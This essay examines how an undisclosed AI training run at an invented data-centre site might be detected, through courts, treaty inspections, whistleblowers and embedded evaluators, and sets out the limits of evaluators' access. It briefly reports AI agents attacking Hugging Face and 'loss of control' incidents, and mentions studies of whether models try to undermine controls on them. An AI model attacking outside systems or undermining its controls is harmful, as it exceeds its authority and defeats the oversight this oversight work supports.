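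American investigators and courts can compel a company to hand over records if they suspect it has broken a law. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole AI industry, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Neither is known to concern a hidden training run. A similar case could reveal training records, but a lawsuit can take years, and secrecy alone may not be illegal.

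AI treaty proposals, such as Plan A, would create stronger powers, including inspections. If a treaty also required chip records, an inspector at the invented site could check the serial numbers in the racks against the manufacturer's delivery records. This would show whether the chips were where their owner said they were, but the inspector would still need job records to learn what the chips had computed.

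Until such a treaty exists, employees are the people most likely to know about a hidden training run. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects safety staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It doesn't give the same protection to someone who goes to a blogger, which is a good reason for analysts to refer such people to a lawyer or an official.

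Staff may still hesitate to come forward. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage someone who knew about a hidden run from reporting it.

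External auditors are another possibility. At the end of September 2026, executives of six large technology companies signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The promise is voluntary and concerns safety practices, which can be audited without searching for undisclosed training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for instance, describes outside assessments as checks on claims about models' capabilities and safeguards.

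### What the embedded evaluators can see

Evaluators who work inside a company could get closer to an answer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company followed the practices it claimed to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

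By mid-October, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

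If Anthropic were the tenant of the invented site, METR might be able to tell the public, without revealing commercial details, whether the alleged run had happened. METR would first need to see the job records for every site Anthropic used.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but none of them is assigned to look for undisclosed training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent reviewing OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

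METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Studying a run that OpenAI has pointed out can't reveal whether OpenAI has left out another. The blogger thezvi also objects, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

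OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can learn. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that it can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

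Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. In a dispute over a hidden run, readers would at least know that someone had asked and received no answer. A refusal would be weak evidence of a run, because a company might refuse for ordinary commercial reasons.

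Access is also of limited use if investigators don't have time to review the material. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Searching a large developer's job records for one hidden run could be a similar task.

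The evaluators' independence is also a problem. Accenture is due to evaluate Anthropic but already runs a joint business group with it. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see.

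Evaluators who need a developer's invitation are least likely to be present where a run is being hidden, since a developer that wanted secrecy could decline to invite them. A law could require companies within its reach to admit evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for American legislation. But if the tenant of the invented site were a foreign government, probably only spies, defectors or treaty inspectors could settle whether it was hiding a run.

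### Do strict standards protect violators?

The nine requirements might favour secretive developers. Analysts can check a lot about a company that names its sites and tenants, but if a company uses holding companies and strict confidentiality agreements, they may be unable to establish more than that a site is a large data centre. At Kangson, strong public evidence took six years to appear. A training run may last only weeks or months, so if analysts wait for proof before giving a warning, the model could already be finished.

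Meeting high standards also costs money. Recent, sharp satellite images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and hobbyists have more trouble paying for them than companies have paying for lawyers. Analysts also already have a reason to be too cautious, because a false alarm is more likely to embarrass them than a missed case.

But analysts who can't meet these requirements can still publish if they limit what they claim. Lewis drew attention to Kangson in 2018 while saying that his team couldn't tell whether it was an enrichment plant. That statement would have remained accurate whatever the building turned out to be. Similarly, an analyst could publish a report describing the invented site as a large data centre with an unknown tenant as soon as the images supported that description, and ask readers for help. Both the title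 and the text should make the uncertainty clear.

Analysts who have evidence too weak or too sensitive to publish can share it confidentially with a regulator or an independent evaluator, since it takes less evidence to justify an inquiry than an accusation. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program similarly tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. For a training run, the period would have to be shorter, and the analyst should usually approach someone other than the AI developer.

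Confidential referral fails if nobody is able and willing to investigate, and a graded claim might then stay at "large data centre" for years. Lowering the standard of proof would not strengthen the evidence. Legislators could help more by requiring large data centres to register and name their users. An analyst could then show a breach with satellite images, a power estimate and the public register, without proving what the chips were computing.
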